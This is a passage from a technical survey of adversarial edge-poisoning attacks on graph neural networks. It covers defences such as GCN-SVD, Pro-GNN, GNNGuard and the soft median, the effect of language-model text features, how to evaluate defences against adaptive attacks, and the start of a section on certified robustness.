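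The choice of r determines how much accuracy the method loses on clean graphs. If r is too small, the approximation loses genuine local structure, and if it is too large, the approximation includes the false edges again. In tests by Cui and colleagues, GCN-SVD lost half a point of accuracy on the clean Cora graph and gained 1.6 points on Citeseer. The method fails when the false edges form a strong pattern, for instance when many share one endpoint. Entezari and colleagues designed it to counter Nettack, an attack that was not designed to evade it.

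### Pruning by a robustness score

*Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (Wang, 2025) scores edges by how poorly the graph matches what a trained model has learned.

1. Train a GNN on the graph and take each node's hidden representation.
2. Build a second graph that links every node to the nodes with the most similar representations.
3. Find ways to assign a number to every node so that linked nodes in the original graph differ as much as possible while linked nodes in the second graph differ as little as possible.
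4. Score each original edge by how much these numbers differ between its ends.
5. Delete the highest-scoring edges and train a new model.

Step 3 is an eigenvalue problem. If ζᵢ are its largest eigenvalues and vᵢ the corresponding eigenvectors, the score of the edge between p and q is

Σ ζᵢ (vᵢ(p) − vᵢ(q))².

A high score means the graph links two nodes that the first model places far apart. The method therefore assumes that the first model's representations are reliable, but if an attacker has already poisoned the graph, that model has also learned from the false edges.

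Wang says the method was tested on three models and three datasets, but gives results only for a GCN on Citeseer. Deleting the top 20% of edges lowered clean accuracy from 68.4% to 66.2%. The attack then added edges between correctly classified test nodes and nodes of other classes.

| Edges added | Original graph | Pruned graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 66.2 |
| 5% | 67.6 | 66.3 |
| 10% | 67.0 | 65.9 |
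| 14.9% (the maximum) | 66.2 | 66.3 |

Pruning the graph lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points for almost no benefit. Wang presents it as a gain in robustness because accuracy on the pruned graph barely changes as the budget grows, but that accuracy is lower than the unpruned graph's at every budget except the largest, where it is 0.1 points higher.

The test also doesn't measure whether the filter removes false edges, because Wang added them after pruning and did not retrain the models. The attack was based on the original model, not the pruned graph. It was also mild, because it linked each target to the node of another class whose representation was most similar to its own, and averaging with a similar neighbour changes little.

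### Learning a cleaner graph during training

Pro-GNN, a method from 2020, does not decide in advance which edges to trust. It trains the GNN together with a new weighted graph S, and minimises

‖A − S‖² + α‖S‖₁ + β‖S‖_* + γ L_train(S, θ) + λ · (feature differences across the edges of S).

The first term keeps S close to the given graph, and the next two favour a graph with few edges and a low rank. L_train is the usual training loss, and the last term penalises edges between dissimilar nodes. The method alternates between updating S and updating the GNN's weights θ.

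Without the rank and training terms, each existing edge has a simple solution. If δ is the feature difference between its ends, the best weight is

s = 1 − (α + λδ)/2,

or zero if this is negative. With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, an edge with δ = 0.3 gets a weight of 0.8, one with δ = 1.5 gets 0.2, and one with δ = 2 disappears. Pro-GNN is thus a soft version of the similarity filter, and the other two terms can rescue an edge that fits the graph's communities or helps to classify the labelled nodes.

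Pro-GNN inherits the assumptions of both GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD, so it needs homophily, useful features and a simple community structure. The training term can also mislead it, since Metattack's edges do much of their harm near the labelled nodes. The original tests used Metattack, Nettack and random changes, none of which was designed to defeat Pro-GNN. The main practical obstacle is computation, because S has an entry for every pair of nodes and the rank term requires a matrix decomposition at every update. This restricts the method to graphs with a few thousand nodes.

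### Adversarial training and the memory problem

In adversarial training, the defender attacks his own model while training it:

minimise over θ, maximise over Ĝ in Φ(G): L_train(f(Ĝ; θ)).

In adversarial training, an attack such as PGD searches for edge changes that raise the loss before each weight update, and the model then trains on the altered graph. If the attack takes 20 gradient steps, training takes roughly 20 times as long. The defence depends on the training attacks resembling real ones. It mainly protects a trained model against later changes to the graph, because the defender has to start from the available graph, which may already be poisoned.

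Early results on graphs overstated robustness because the test nodes were part of the training graph. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, by Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, shows that a model can become perfectly robust in this setting by storing its predictions. Suppose a GCN classifies every node of the clean Cora graph with 83% accuracy, and a program stores these predictions. If someone later alters the edges, the program still returns the stored classes, so its accuracy is 83% both on the clean graph and under any attack. However, it hasn't learned to resist false edges, and it can't classify new nodes.

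Real models don't contain such a table, but self-training brings them closer to having one. The model first predicts pseudo-labels for the unlabelled nodes and then trains on them too, so it can learn to associate a test node's own features with its clean-graph prediction. Earlier work credited adversarial training with robustness that Gosch, Geisler and colleagues attribute mostly to self-training.

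Their remedy is to remove the test nodes from the graph during training and add them back only for the test. They also replace the GCN with models that learn how much weight to give to nodes at each distance, including the node itself. Such a model can respond to attacks during training by giving less weight to a node's neighbours. A GCN can hardly do this because its averaging is fixed. With both changes, adversarial training did improve robustness in tests where the attacks followed the defended model's own gradients.

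The memory trick doesn't work against poisoning, because the defender never sees the clean graph and any stored predictions come from a poisoned model. So the correction makes adversarial training a credible defence for models that stay in use while the graph changes, but it provides little evidence about a graph poisoned before training.

### Small initial weights and early stopping

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, propose a defence that requires no extra computation. They prove an upper bound on how far an attack can move a trained GCN's output. For a GCN with T layers after t epochs of training, define for each layer

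Bᵢ = 2ᵗ‖W₀‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹‖W_*‖,

where W₀ is the layer's initial weight matrix and W_* the one towards which training converges. If P is the product of all the Bᵢ, the bound for edge changes within a budget ε is

ε · ‖X‖ · P · (1 + T·P).

The bound grows with the size of the initial weights and the number of epochs, t, so Ennadir and colleagues recommend small initial weights and stopping early. The bound is useless as a guarantee because 2ᵗ alone is about 10⁶⁰ after 200 epochs. They note that (1 + ηL)ᵗ can replace 2ᵗ, where η is the learning rate and L measures how quickly the gradient can change, and that this is roughly 1 + tηL. That approximation holds only while tηL is small. With ηL = 0.01 and 200 epochs, it gives 3, but the true value is 7.3. A smaller upper bound also doesn't prove that a model is more robust.

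The experiments are therefore more informative than the theory. Ennadir and colleagues attacked two-layer GCNs on Cora and Citeseer with Meta-Self and PGD at rates from 10% to 40%, repeating each experiment ten times. Neither attack was designed around the choice of initial weights. Larger initial weights led to larger losses in every case, and at rates of 30% and 40% the gap between the best and worst settings was 5 to 15 points. Their largest gap, about 60 points, came from an ordinary neural network that recognises handwritten digits, not from a graph model.

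During training, clean accuracy rose and levelled off, while accuracy under attack peaked and then fell. Stopping at the peak leaves clean accuracy slightly lower, and a defender has to simulate an attack to find the peak. Initial weights close to zero can stop the model from learning properly, so the advice is to try several scales and keep the smallest one that doesn't lower clean accuracy.

### Giving suspicious neighbours less weight

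Some models leave the graph as it is and change how they combine neighbours. GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik introduced in 2020, compares the representations of linked nodes in every layer and weights each neighbour by its share of the total similarity. If a node has three neighbours with similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the neighbours get weights of 0.375, 0.328 and 0.047, and the node's own representation gets the remaining 0.25. A learned rule can drop the weakest edges. The original tests used existing attacks, including Nettack and Metattack, that were not adapted to GNNGuard.

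The comparison becomes less reliable after the first layer, because averaging makes linked nodes more alike. In the four-paper example, papers 1 and 3 start with a cosine similarity of 0.71. After the attacker links them and an ordinary GCN layer averages their neighbourhoods, both have the row (0.622, 0.667), so their similarity is 1. GNNGuard reduces this problem by carrying over part of each edge's weight from one layer to the next, so a low weight from an early layer still affects later ones. Like GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard needs homophily and useful features.

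The soft median of Geisler and colleagues compares each neighbour with the rest of the neighbourhood instead. It first takes the median of every feature over the neighbours, then weights each neighbour by

exp(−distance from the median / (T√d)),

scaled so that the weights add up to one. Here d is the number of features, and T is a temperature that moves the result from the most central neighbour (low T) to the plain average (high T).

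With a single feature and T = 1, suppose the true neighbours have the values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker adds one with the value 5. The plain average rises to 2.0, while the soft median is 1.03. If the attacker adds four such neighbours, they outnumber the true ones and the soft median moves to 4.95. The soft median therefore protects nodes with many true links well but gives hardly any protection to nodes with one or two, and the average paper in Cora has only four links.

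Geisler and colleagues' transfer test on Cora-ML applied edge changes computed for an ordinary GCN with the tanh margin to a soft-median model. At a 10% rate, the soft-median model was almost ten points more accurate than the GCN. However, the changes were not designed for the soft-median model, and neither model was trained on the altered graph. The computation the soft-median method needs grows with the number of edges, so it also works on very large graphs.

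RGCN and SimPGCN are also common baselines. RGCN represents each node by a mean and a variance and gives less weight to neighbours with a high variance, on the assumption that these are more likely to have been attacked. SimPGCN adds a second graph that links nodes with similar features, which an attacker who changes only edges can't alter. In the 25% test by Cui and colleagues on PubMed, SimPGCN kept 77.1% accuracy and the GCN kept 62.5%. SimPGCN is a good choice where features are reliable. It also did better than the GCN on graphs without homophily, because it doesn't delete edges between dissimilar nodes.

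### Language-model features as protection

If most defences depend on node features, better features should help. Ma and colleagues tested this in March 2026 by combining eight ways of turning a node's text into features with three GNNs (GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE). Some take the features directly from a large language model such as LLaMA-2, and others from a smaller text model such as E5-Large. TAPE prompts GPT-3.5 to explain the text, then encodes both the text and the explanation with a smaller model.

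The experiments used 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and the rest for testing, and results were averaged over five runs. The untargeted attacks were Metattack and PGA, at rates of up to 20%, and DICE, at up to 40%. PGA concentrates its budget on vulnerable nodes. None of the three attacks was designed with the language-model features in mind. The table gives the GCN's accuracy in per cent before and after Metattack changed 20% of the edges.

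| Graph | Simple word features | TAPE | E5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0 → 74.6 | 81.7 → 78.0 | 84.4 → 80.6 |
| PubMed | 86.2 → 74.1 | 93.1 → 84.9 | 93.1 → 84.7 |
| Amazon products (sample) | 66.0 → 63.8 | 85.9 → 84.3 | 85.0 → 83.2 |
| arXiv papers from 2023 on (sample) | 57.7 → 51.0 | 74.5 → 71.3 | 73.1 → 70.0 |

The better features reduce the loss on every graph, but most of their advantage exists before the attack. On the arXiv graph, Ma and colleagues report a relative gain of 39.78% under Metattack, or 20.3 points. The clean graph already shows 16.8 of these points, and resistance to the attack accounts for the other 3.6.

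Some language models did not help. With LLaMA-2 features, the GCN lost 14.8 points on PubMed and ended below a GCN with simple word features. On Cora, ModernBERT features were worse than simple ones both before and after the attack. The choice of GNN also mattered. GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own representation separate from its neighbours', lost only 0.4 points on PubMed with TAPE features.

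TAPE and E5-Large probably did well because their features are almost enough for the task without the graph. On PubMed, 92% of a paper's nearest neighbours by TAPE features belong to its own class, compared with 76% for simple word features. Ma and colleagues did not test a classifier that uses the same features and no edges. Edge changes can't affect such a classifier, so comparing the GNN with it would show whether the GNN is still worth using.

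A language model may also have seen the benchmark papers and their topics during training, so Ma and colleagues included arXiv papers from 2023 on. GPT-3.5 and E5-Large are unlikely to have seen these, although some of the newer models tested may have. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned E5-Large with increasing amounts of test data. Accuracy rose, but the share of it lost under attack stayed about the same, so having seen the data probably doesn't explain the robustness.

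The attack was weaker than usual. The GCN with simple features lost 6.4 points on Cora at a 20% rate, compared with a loss of 44.7 points at 25% in Jin and colleagues' runs of Metattack. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well these features would work against Metattack at full strength.

Relying on text also gives the attacker another target. When Ma and colleagues combined Metattack with MAYA, an attack that rewrites sentences in the training texts, the GCN with E5-Large features fell from 84.7% to 77.1% on PubMed. With simple features, it fell only from 74.1% to 73.4%. The advantage of E5-Large over simple features therefore shrank from 10.6 points to 3.7.

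Ma and colleagues also used the new features to filter edges, removing any edge between two texts whose features have too low a cosine similarity. After Metattack, the filter raised the accuracy of the GCN with TAPE features from 84.9% to 94.2% on PubMed and from 71.3% to 74.9% on the arXiv graph, but made no difference on Cora. The attacks were not adapted to the filter. Accuracy on PubMed was higher than the 93.1% for the clean graph, so the filter must also remove genuine edges that lower the GCN's accuracy.

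The comparison with older defences is less convincing. RGCN and SimPGCN were tested with only the simple features, and SimPGCN reached just 42.9% on Cora, about 32 points below the undefended GCN. Cui and colleagues measured 76.7% for SimPGCN on Cora at the same rate under a different attack, so poor settings are a likely explanation for the low score.

### GJDNet and graphs without homophily

GJDNet, which Cui and colleagues presented in June 2026, is meant to work with or without homophily. It projects the features into three separate spaces and computes the similarity of linked nodes in each, so that two nodes can be alike in one respect and different in another. For every node, it then takes the mean or median similarity in the neighbourhood and filters out neighbours whose similarity is too far above or below it. It can therefore remove neighbours that are suspiciously similar, whereas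 a Jaccard filter removes only dissimilar ones.

The final step partly undoes this. It sums over all the original edges, including those the filter excluded, and splits each edge's influence among the three spaces with weights that add up to one. Under the published formulas, this step can therefore move a false edge's influence between spaces but can't remove it.

GJDNet also changes how nodes are classified. During training, it pulls the labelled nodes of each class together and pushes the class centres apart. It then draws a sphere around each class, just large enough to contain all its labelled nodes, and rejects any node that falls outside every sphere. Under an attack on 5% of the edges, it rejected 46% to 78% of the affected test nodes, depending on the graph. Cui and colleagues don't report how many unaffected nodes it rejected, or how rejected nodes count towards accuracy. A single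 outlier among the labelled nodes would also enlarge its class's sphere.

The table gives accuracy in the same min-max test as before, with 25% of the edges changed. The attack was not designed with GJDNet in mind.

| Graph | GCN | SimPGCN | GJDNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.3 → 73.9 | 82.9 → 75.2 | 85.6 → 77.7 |
| Citeseer | 72.3 → 67.7 | 74.0 → 70.0 | 76.5 → 70.1 |
| PubMed | 85.9 → 62.5 | 87.5 → 77.1 | 88.2 → 68.0 |
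| Amazon Photo | 86.7 → 64.5 | 87.2 → 69.3 | 96.4 → 74.9 |
| Cornell | 34.2 → 30.1 | 46.9 → 42.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| Texas | 46.4 → 41.6 | 58.3 → 53.8 | 66.7 → 60.5 |
| Wisconsin | 40.5 → 36.5 | 60.9 → 56.2 | 61.4 → 57.2 |
| Actor | 26.1 → 25.0 | 27.9 → 26.1 | 33.4 → 28.6 |

GJDNet has the highest accuracy after the attack on every graph except PubMed. But it loses 10.0 points on average, compared with 9.2 for the undefended GCN and 7.0 for SimPGCN. It is more accurate on these graphs, but the figures don't show that it is more robust. The other attacks, Nettack and random changes, were not designed against GJDNet either, and Cui and colleagues did not test it with Metattack.

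Tests with parts of GJDNet switched off suggest that the separate spaces matter most where homophily is low. With 5% of the edges changed, removing the separate spaces lowered accuracy from 53.8% to 33.8% on Cornell, but only from 85.5% to 83.9% on Cora. GJDNet's running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of edges, so it should scale better than Pro-GNN.

### A guide to choosing

The first step is to train a classifier on the features alone. Edge changes can't affect it, so a defended GNN under attack has to be more accurate than this classifier. Zügner and Günnemann's logistic regression beat a GCN on Citeseer after an attack on 5% of the edges, and language-model features make such a result more likely. If the GNN's lead on the clean graph is small, leaving out the edges is the best defence.

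The defender can next estimate homophily from the edges that join two labelled nodes. On Cora with 10% of the nodes labelled, there are only about 50 such edges, so the estimate can easily be off by ten percentage points. Poisoning also lowers the estimate on a homophilous graph. It is still accurate enough to distinguish Cora, where about 80% of edges join nodes of the same class, from Texas, where few do.

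| Situation | What to try first | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Homophily, good features, a few thousand nodes | A similarity filter with GraphSAGE, then Pro-GNN | Genuine edges between dissimilar nodes |
| Homophily, good features, a large graph | A similarity filter, GNNGuard or the soft median | Nodes with one or two links |
| Homophily, poor or no features | GCN-SVD, or the soft median if the graph is dense | False edges that form a strong pattern |
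| Little homophily | Features alone, SimPGCN or GJDNet | Similarity filters, which cut the wrong edges |
| Nodes with rich text | Fine-tuned text features with GraphSAGE and a cosine filter | Altered texts |
| A trained model on a changing graph | Adversarial training, tested on nodes left out of training | Training time |

Smaller initial weights and earlier stopping are easy to try with any of these defences. Thresholds, ranks and temperatures should be chosen on the validation nodes, never on the test nodes. The undefended model should use the same features as the defended one, because otherwise a gain from better features could be mistaken for a gain from the defence.

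## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

In almost all the tests of defences so far, the attacker computed the edge changes against an ordinary GCN. A defence's good accuracy on the poisoned graph is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker chose the changes to harm a different model.

Suppose Metattack makes 253 edge changes to Cora, a rate of 5%, and 226 of them are additions. If a similarity filter removes 200 of the added edges, the defended model trains on a graph with 53 changes, a rate of about 1%. A paper that reports the model's accuracy "at 5%" has in effect tested it at 1%. An attacker who knew about the filter would use the whole budget on changes that pass it. Those changes may do less harm per edge, so the filter could still help, but measuring how much requires a test against such an attacker.

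An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defence under test. Researchers who study image classifiers have long treated such attacks as the standard. Carlini and Wagner circumvented ten methods for detecting altered images in 2017, and Athalye and colleagues broke seven of nine defences a year later. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that work on graphs had almost completely ignored adaptive attacks.

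### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories. Before running any experiments, they picked seven, each usually the most cited in its category. They then adapted standard attacks, such as PGD and Metattack, to each defence.

| Defence | Main adaptation of the attack |
|---|---|
| GCN-Jaccard | Consider only edges that the filter keeps |
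| GCN-SVD | Estimate how much of each change survives the low-rank step |
| Pro-GNN | Drop the rank term and attack several models trained with different seeds |
| GRAND | Use one random alteration of the features per training step and keep the seed fixed |
| GNNGuard | Let gradients pass through the similarity cut-off |
| RGCN | Use ordinary gradients, with one constant raised for numerical stability |
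| Soft median | Compute distances to all nodes, so that missing edges also have a gradient |

The GRAND defence blanks out the features of random nodes during training and trains the model to make the same predictions whichever nodes are blanked. The simplifications apply only while the attacker searches for edge changes, and the final test uses the complete defence.

GCN-SVD needed a new approximation because the gradient of a singular value decomposition is unstable. Let P be the matrix that projects onto the r patterns that the defence keeps. The attack multiplies each possible change between nodes i and j by the weight

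Wᵢⱼ = (Pᵢᵢ + Pⱼⱼ)/2.

With r = 4, a graph of two separate stars, each with a hub and four leaves, has Pᵢᵢ = 1 for a hub and 0.25 for a leaf. A new link between the hubs therefore has a weight of 1, and a link between leaves of different stars has a weight of 0.25, so the attack is more likely to link the hubs. The adjacency matrix then still has only four non-zero singular values, so the defence keeps the false link at full strength. On the real graphs, the strongest attacks on GCN-SVD also linked nodes with very many neighbours.

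The first working attack on GCN-SVD took about three days to develop, and the one on GCN-Jaccard took half an hour.

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested the defences on Citeseer and on a graph they call Cora ML, although its 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges are those of Cora. They used five random splits, each with 10% of nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Budgets for untargeted attacks went up to 15% of the edges. The attacker knew the model, its weights and all the data. Many defences did badly with their original settings, so they tuned the defences to resist adaptive attacks without losing clean accuracy, and tuned the undefended GCN in the same way.

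Metattack and Meta-PGD were the strongest attacks in the poisoning tests. Changing 2.5% of the edges, about 126 on Cora, reduced GCN-SVD's accuracy to 24%. In the evasion tests, PGD was nearly always the strongest attack. At a 5% budget, GCN-SVD's accuracy fell to 9%, below the 14% expected from random guessing among seven classes.

The other defences did not fail as badly, but almost half of the seven did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the rest were about equal to it. GRAND and the soft median kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than originally reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora.

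Adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by an average of 40% compared with attacks transferred from a GCN, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of the comparisons. The 40% is a reduction in the area under a curve, not in accuracy. For untargeted attacks, the area counts only accuracy above that of a classifier that ignores the edges. If that classifier reaches 60% accuracy, a fall from 80% to 75% therefore counts as a loss of a quarter.

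GCN-SVD also raises the average. If the figure is a simple mean over the seven defences and GCN-SVD lost its entire area, the other six lost about 30% on average.

The comparison with the GCN may make the defences look stronger than they are. Researchers have refined attacks on the GCN for years, but of the seven defences, only GCN-SVD and the soft median had faced adaptive attacks from their inventors. The new attacks did more harm to both than those earlier ones. A later attack is therefore more likely to lower the defences' results than the GCN's.

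The study left out adversarial training, partly because an adaptive poisoning attack on it would have to simulate many attacks within each training run. The study also suggests that adversarial training on a poisoned graph could reinforce the poisoning.

### Replies and newer tests

One reply is that real attackers rarely know the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that this makes transferred attacks relevant to security. Ngo and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark around attackers and defenders who don't know each other's methods.

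Some defences do well under that assumption. In the test on Cora with one edge change per target, GNNGuard cut Nettack's success rate after retraining from about a third to 7.5%. Across three citation graphs and seven attacks, its misclassification rate averaged 5.9% under poisoning and 5.0% under evasion.

The same benchmark also contains evidence that transferred attacks are a poor test. Its simplest attack picks edges by the degree and features of the nodes, without a surrogate or gradients. This attack was the weakest of the seven against undefended models on the citation graphs, but against defended models it was the strongest in 18 of 45 poisoning settings and 19 of 45 evasion settings. The more elaborate attacks seem to lose much of their advantage when the victim is unlike the surrogate.

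Ngo and colleagues also ran PR-BCD directly on defended models and found only marginal differences from the transferred version. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2022 results, because running a gradient attack on a defended model doesn't solve the problems that Mujkanovic's group had to work around, such as cut-offs that block the gradient. The benchmark explicitly excludes attacks designed to get around a defence's core mechanism.

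Secrecy is a weak basis for a defence, because the methods and often the code are public. In *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. They conclude that a general defence should stay partly robust against an attacker who knows something about it.

Other defenders have started to run adaptive tests. *RGDM* presents a defence that adds synthetic structure to a graph before another robust model, SG-GSR, trains on it. Its adaptive test applies Metattack at a 25% rate to the augmented graph, and SG-GSR still does better with the added structure than without it. This test is stricter than usual because the defence can't clean up changes made after it has run. But it doesn't cover a real attacker, who can alter only the original graph and would look for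 changes that lead the defence to generate harmful structure.

*GPromptShield* (2026) accepts the criticism and attributes the weakness to reliance on one hand-picked property, such as feature similarity. It favours an approach by Li and colleagues, who train a detector on adversarial edges to recognise edges unlike the original ones. Such a detector may be harder to evade than a fixed rule, but it also needs an adaptive test, because an attacker with a copy can add the detector's score to the attack loss.

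A failed attack does not prove that a model is safe, because even a careful gradient attack may miss the worst case. *EvA* reports that its evolutionary search did more harm than all previous attacks, including against models adversarially trained with a 20% budget.

### What the Graph Robustness Benchmark standardised

Zheng and colleagues created the Graph Robustness Benchmark (GRB) because papers used different splits and constraints, and mostly tiny graphs. It has five graphs with between 2,680 and 659,574 nodes, shared code for attacks and defences, and public leaderboards. GRB tests only evasion attacks. The model trains on clean data that excludes the test nodes, and the attacker then changes edges or adds nodes. The attacker does not know the model but can query it a limited number of times.

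GRB sets aside the 5% of nodes with the fewest links and the 5% with the most, then divides the rest by degree into three equal groups and draws test nodes from each. Attacks did more harm to the groups whose nodes had fewer links.

GRB ranks defences by a weighted average of their accuracies under all the attacks. It sorts each defence's accuracies from lowest to highest and gives the i-th a weight proportional to 1/i², so a defence can't make up for one bad failure by resisting several weak attacks. With accuracies of 50%, 70% and 75%, the weights are 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08, and the score is 55.7%, compared with a plain average of 65%.

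Two general techniques, layer normalisation and adversarial training, outperformed the defences designed for graphs. On the largest graph, the strongest attack that adds nodes lowered a GAT's accuracy from 68.0% to 56.6%, but lowered an adversarially trained GAT's accuracy only from 67.9% to 67.7%. However, the attacker computed the attack against a surrogate model, so the result may not hold against an adaptive attack.

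GRB does not seem to have become the standard for poisoning research. Its code supports poisoning attacks, but its standard scenarios exclude them. Ngo and colleagues discussed it in 2026 but built their own benchmark to cover poisoning, targeted attacks and graphs without homophily. Ma and colleagues also wrote their own framework for testing GNNs with language-model features.

### A procedure for testing a defence

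1. Draw at least five random splits of the nodes and train every model with at least three seeds on each. Compute the attack separately for each split.
2. Tune an undefended GCN as carefully as the defence, using the validation nodes. In one case in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, tuning the victim shifted the misclassification rate by an average of 15 points.
3. Train a classifier on the features alone, with the same features that the defended model uses.
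4. Change random edges. An attack that does no more harm than this is probably faulty.
5. Transfer the strongest attack on the GCN to the defence. Then try the collection of altered graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues published as a first test. The attacks they had computed against Pro-GNN transferred especially well.
6. Design an adaptive attack. Start from the best transferred changes, replace any part of the defence that blocks the gradient, and use a margin-based loss. Test the result on the unmodified defence.
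7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 at several budgets, for example 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 15%, and report poisoning and evasion separately.

Testing poisoning with five splits, three seeds, five budgets, three attacks and two models requires 450 training runs, plus 30 on the clean graph. The features-only classifier requires 15 runs.

If any altered graph in the published collection from step 5 removes a defence's advantage, the defence is not robust in the worst case, but passing on all of them does not show that the defence is robust. GCN-SVD, for example, would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs made to attack it. In the experiments with untargeted attacks, the attack designed for a model was the strongest against it in 15 of 16 cases.

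### Accuracy against budget

Zheng and colleagues found that methods ranked nearly the same at different budgets, so they used a single budget for their leaderboards. The ranking won't stay the same for every pair of defences. The invented example below shows accuracy, in per cent, under the strongest attack found at each budget.

| Changed edges | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
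| Defence A | 84 | 78 | 68 | 56 | 48 |
| Defence B | 80 | 76 | 71 | 66 | 62 |
| Features only | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |

Defence A is two points more accurate than defence B at an attack budget of 5% and ten points less accurate at 15%. If accuracy falls linearly between the budgets tested, the two are equally accurate at about 7%. A paper that reported only one of these results would not show that the better defence depends on the budget.

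Each point on such a curve is the lowest accuracy that any attack produces at that budget. An attacker doesn't have to use the whole budget, so an attack found at a smaller budget also counts at larger ones. If an attack at 5% lowers accuracy to 69% and the best one found at 10% lowers it only to 70%, the curve is at 69% for both budgets.

Averaging over the curve gives a single number, but the result depends on where the average stops. Up to 10%, A averages 77.0% and B 75.8%. Up to 15%, A averages 72.0% and B 73.3%. To avoid choosing an endpoint, Mujkanovic and colleagues stop where the model becomes no better than a features-only classifier. Their measure, relative area under the curve (RAUC), is

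∫₀^{b₀} (c(b) − a) db,

where c(b) is the accuracy at budget b, a is the accuracy of the features-only classifier, and b₀ is the budget at which the curve falls to a. They then rescale it so that 0% matches the features-only classifier and 100% means perfect accuracy.

Before rescaling, A has an area of 157.5 and reaches the features-only line at 12.5%. B has an area of 180 and reaches it at 20%. B does better on both measures, but someone confident that an attacker can't change more than 5% of the edges should still choose A. The summary is useful for comparing many models, but it can't replace the curve.

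Ma and colleagues use the relative drop in accuracy, the accuracy lost divided by the clean accuracy. At 5%, the drop is 7.1% for A and 5.0% for B, so B looks more robust even though A is more accurate both before and after the attack. A model with poor clean accuracy has less accuracy to lose, so a relative drop should always appear next to the accuracies.

### Signs of a flawed evaluation

| Problem | How it shows |
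|---|---|
| Weak surrogate or badly tuned attack | The attack barely beats random changes, or an undefended GCN loses far less than in earlier work on the same graph |
| Blocked gradients | The adaptive attack does less harm than a transferred one, or a larger budget does no more harm |
| Untuned baseline | The undefended GCN has default settings, while the defence has settings chosen for each graph |
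| A model that ignores the edges | Accuracy stays the same at every budget and is close to that of the features-only classifier |
| Noise mistaken for a gain | The confidence intervals overlap, and the paper doesn't compare the models split by split |
| Attack tuned on test accuracy | The paper doesn't explain how the experimenters chose the attack's settings |
| Very small graph | A few nodes account for the whole difference |
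| Reused poisoned graph | Every defence faces the same downloaded file, with one split and no adaptive attack |

A defence can get a perfect score by ignoring the graph's edges. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, GNNGuard deleted every edge of Chameleon, a graph with little homophily, and no attack caused a misclassification. The benchmark counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, so the score doesn't reflect any accuracy lost by deleting the edges.

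Two models can differ in accuracy even when their intervals overlap. Some splits are harder than others for every model, which widens all the intervals. Suppose a defence beats the GCN by 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.1 points on five splits. The mean gain is 1.1 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.4, even if each model's own accuracy varies by several points between splits. Repeating the training with new seeds on one poisoned graph measures only training noise, so it gives intervals that are too narrow.

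Tuning an attack on test accuracy is valid for estimating the worst case, where the attacker knows everything, but not for supporting a claim about a grey-box attacker. Even in the worst case, picking the lowest of many noisy accuracies exaggerates the damage. If ten equally strong attacks give accuracies with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest will be about 1.5 points below the average. To avoid this bias, experimenters should choose the attack with one set of seeds and measure it with another. They should also give the defence and the baseline the same number of attempts.

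On a small graph, having few test nodes can be enough to hide a real difference. In Texas, a test set with 80% of the nodes has 146 nodes, so an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about eight points. On Cora, with 1,988 test nodes and an accuracy of 80%, the margin is just under two points. Averaging over splits reduces this error less than it seems to, because the splits share most of their test nodes.

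A reused poisoned graph makes results easy to compare, but it contains only changes computed against an older model. If many research groups tune their defences on the same file, those defences may overfit to those changes. It also has to be clear which version of the graph the file contains. Ngo and colleagues list Cora with 2,708 nodes, the count for the full graph, but 5,069 edges, the count for its largest connected component. Their pseudocode also counts a correct prediction as a success for the attacker, so anyone who copies it has to reverse that line.

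## Certificates that hold against any attack within a budget

A certificate proves that no alteration within a stated budget can change a prediction, whatever method the attacker uses. Attacks give an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, which adaptive attacks can lower, while certificates give a lower bound, which better proofs can raise. If an attack with 253 edge changes lowers accuracy to 67%, worst-case accuracy at that budget is at most 67%. If a certificate covers correct predictions for 60% of the test nodes at 10 changes, worst-case accuracy at 10 changes is at least 60%.

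The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions provably can't change within the budget. At a budget of zero, it equals ordinary accuracy.

Most certificates for GNNs cover evasion, where the weights are fixed and the proof concerns a single model. A poisoning certificate has to cover every model that could result from training on an altered graph. On Cora, a budget of one edge change allows 3.1 million training graphs.

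The two kinds of certificate are easy to confuse. Ma and colleagues trained models on graphs poisoned by Metattack, then computed certificates for those models from 10,000 random samples at 95% confidence. These certificates bound the effect of further changes on the trained model, but not the harm Metattack had already done. A prediction that poisoning has made wrong can still be very stable under further changes.

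### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces a model's prediction with a vote over randomly altered copies of the graph. Wang and colleagues describe the evasion version in four steps.

1. Make N noisy copies of the graph. Each node pair keeps its status (linked or not) with probability β and flips with probability 1 − β.
2. Run the trained model on every copy and count its votes for each class at the node in question.
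3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the probability that the model picks the winning class on a random copy. The bound holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.
4. Convert p into a certified size K, the number of edge changes that provably can't alter the outcome.

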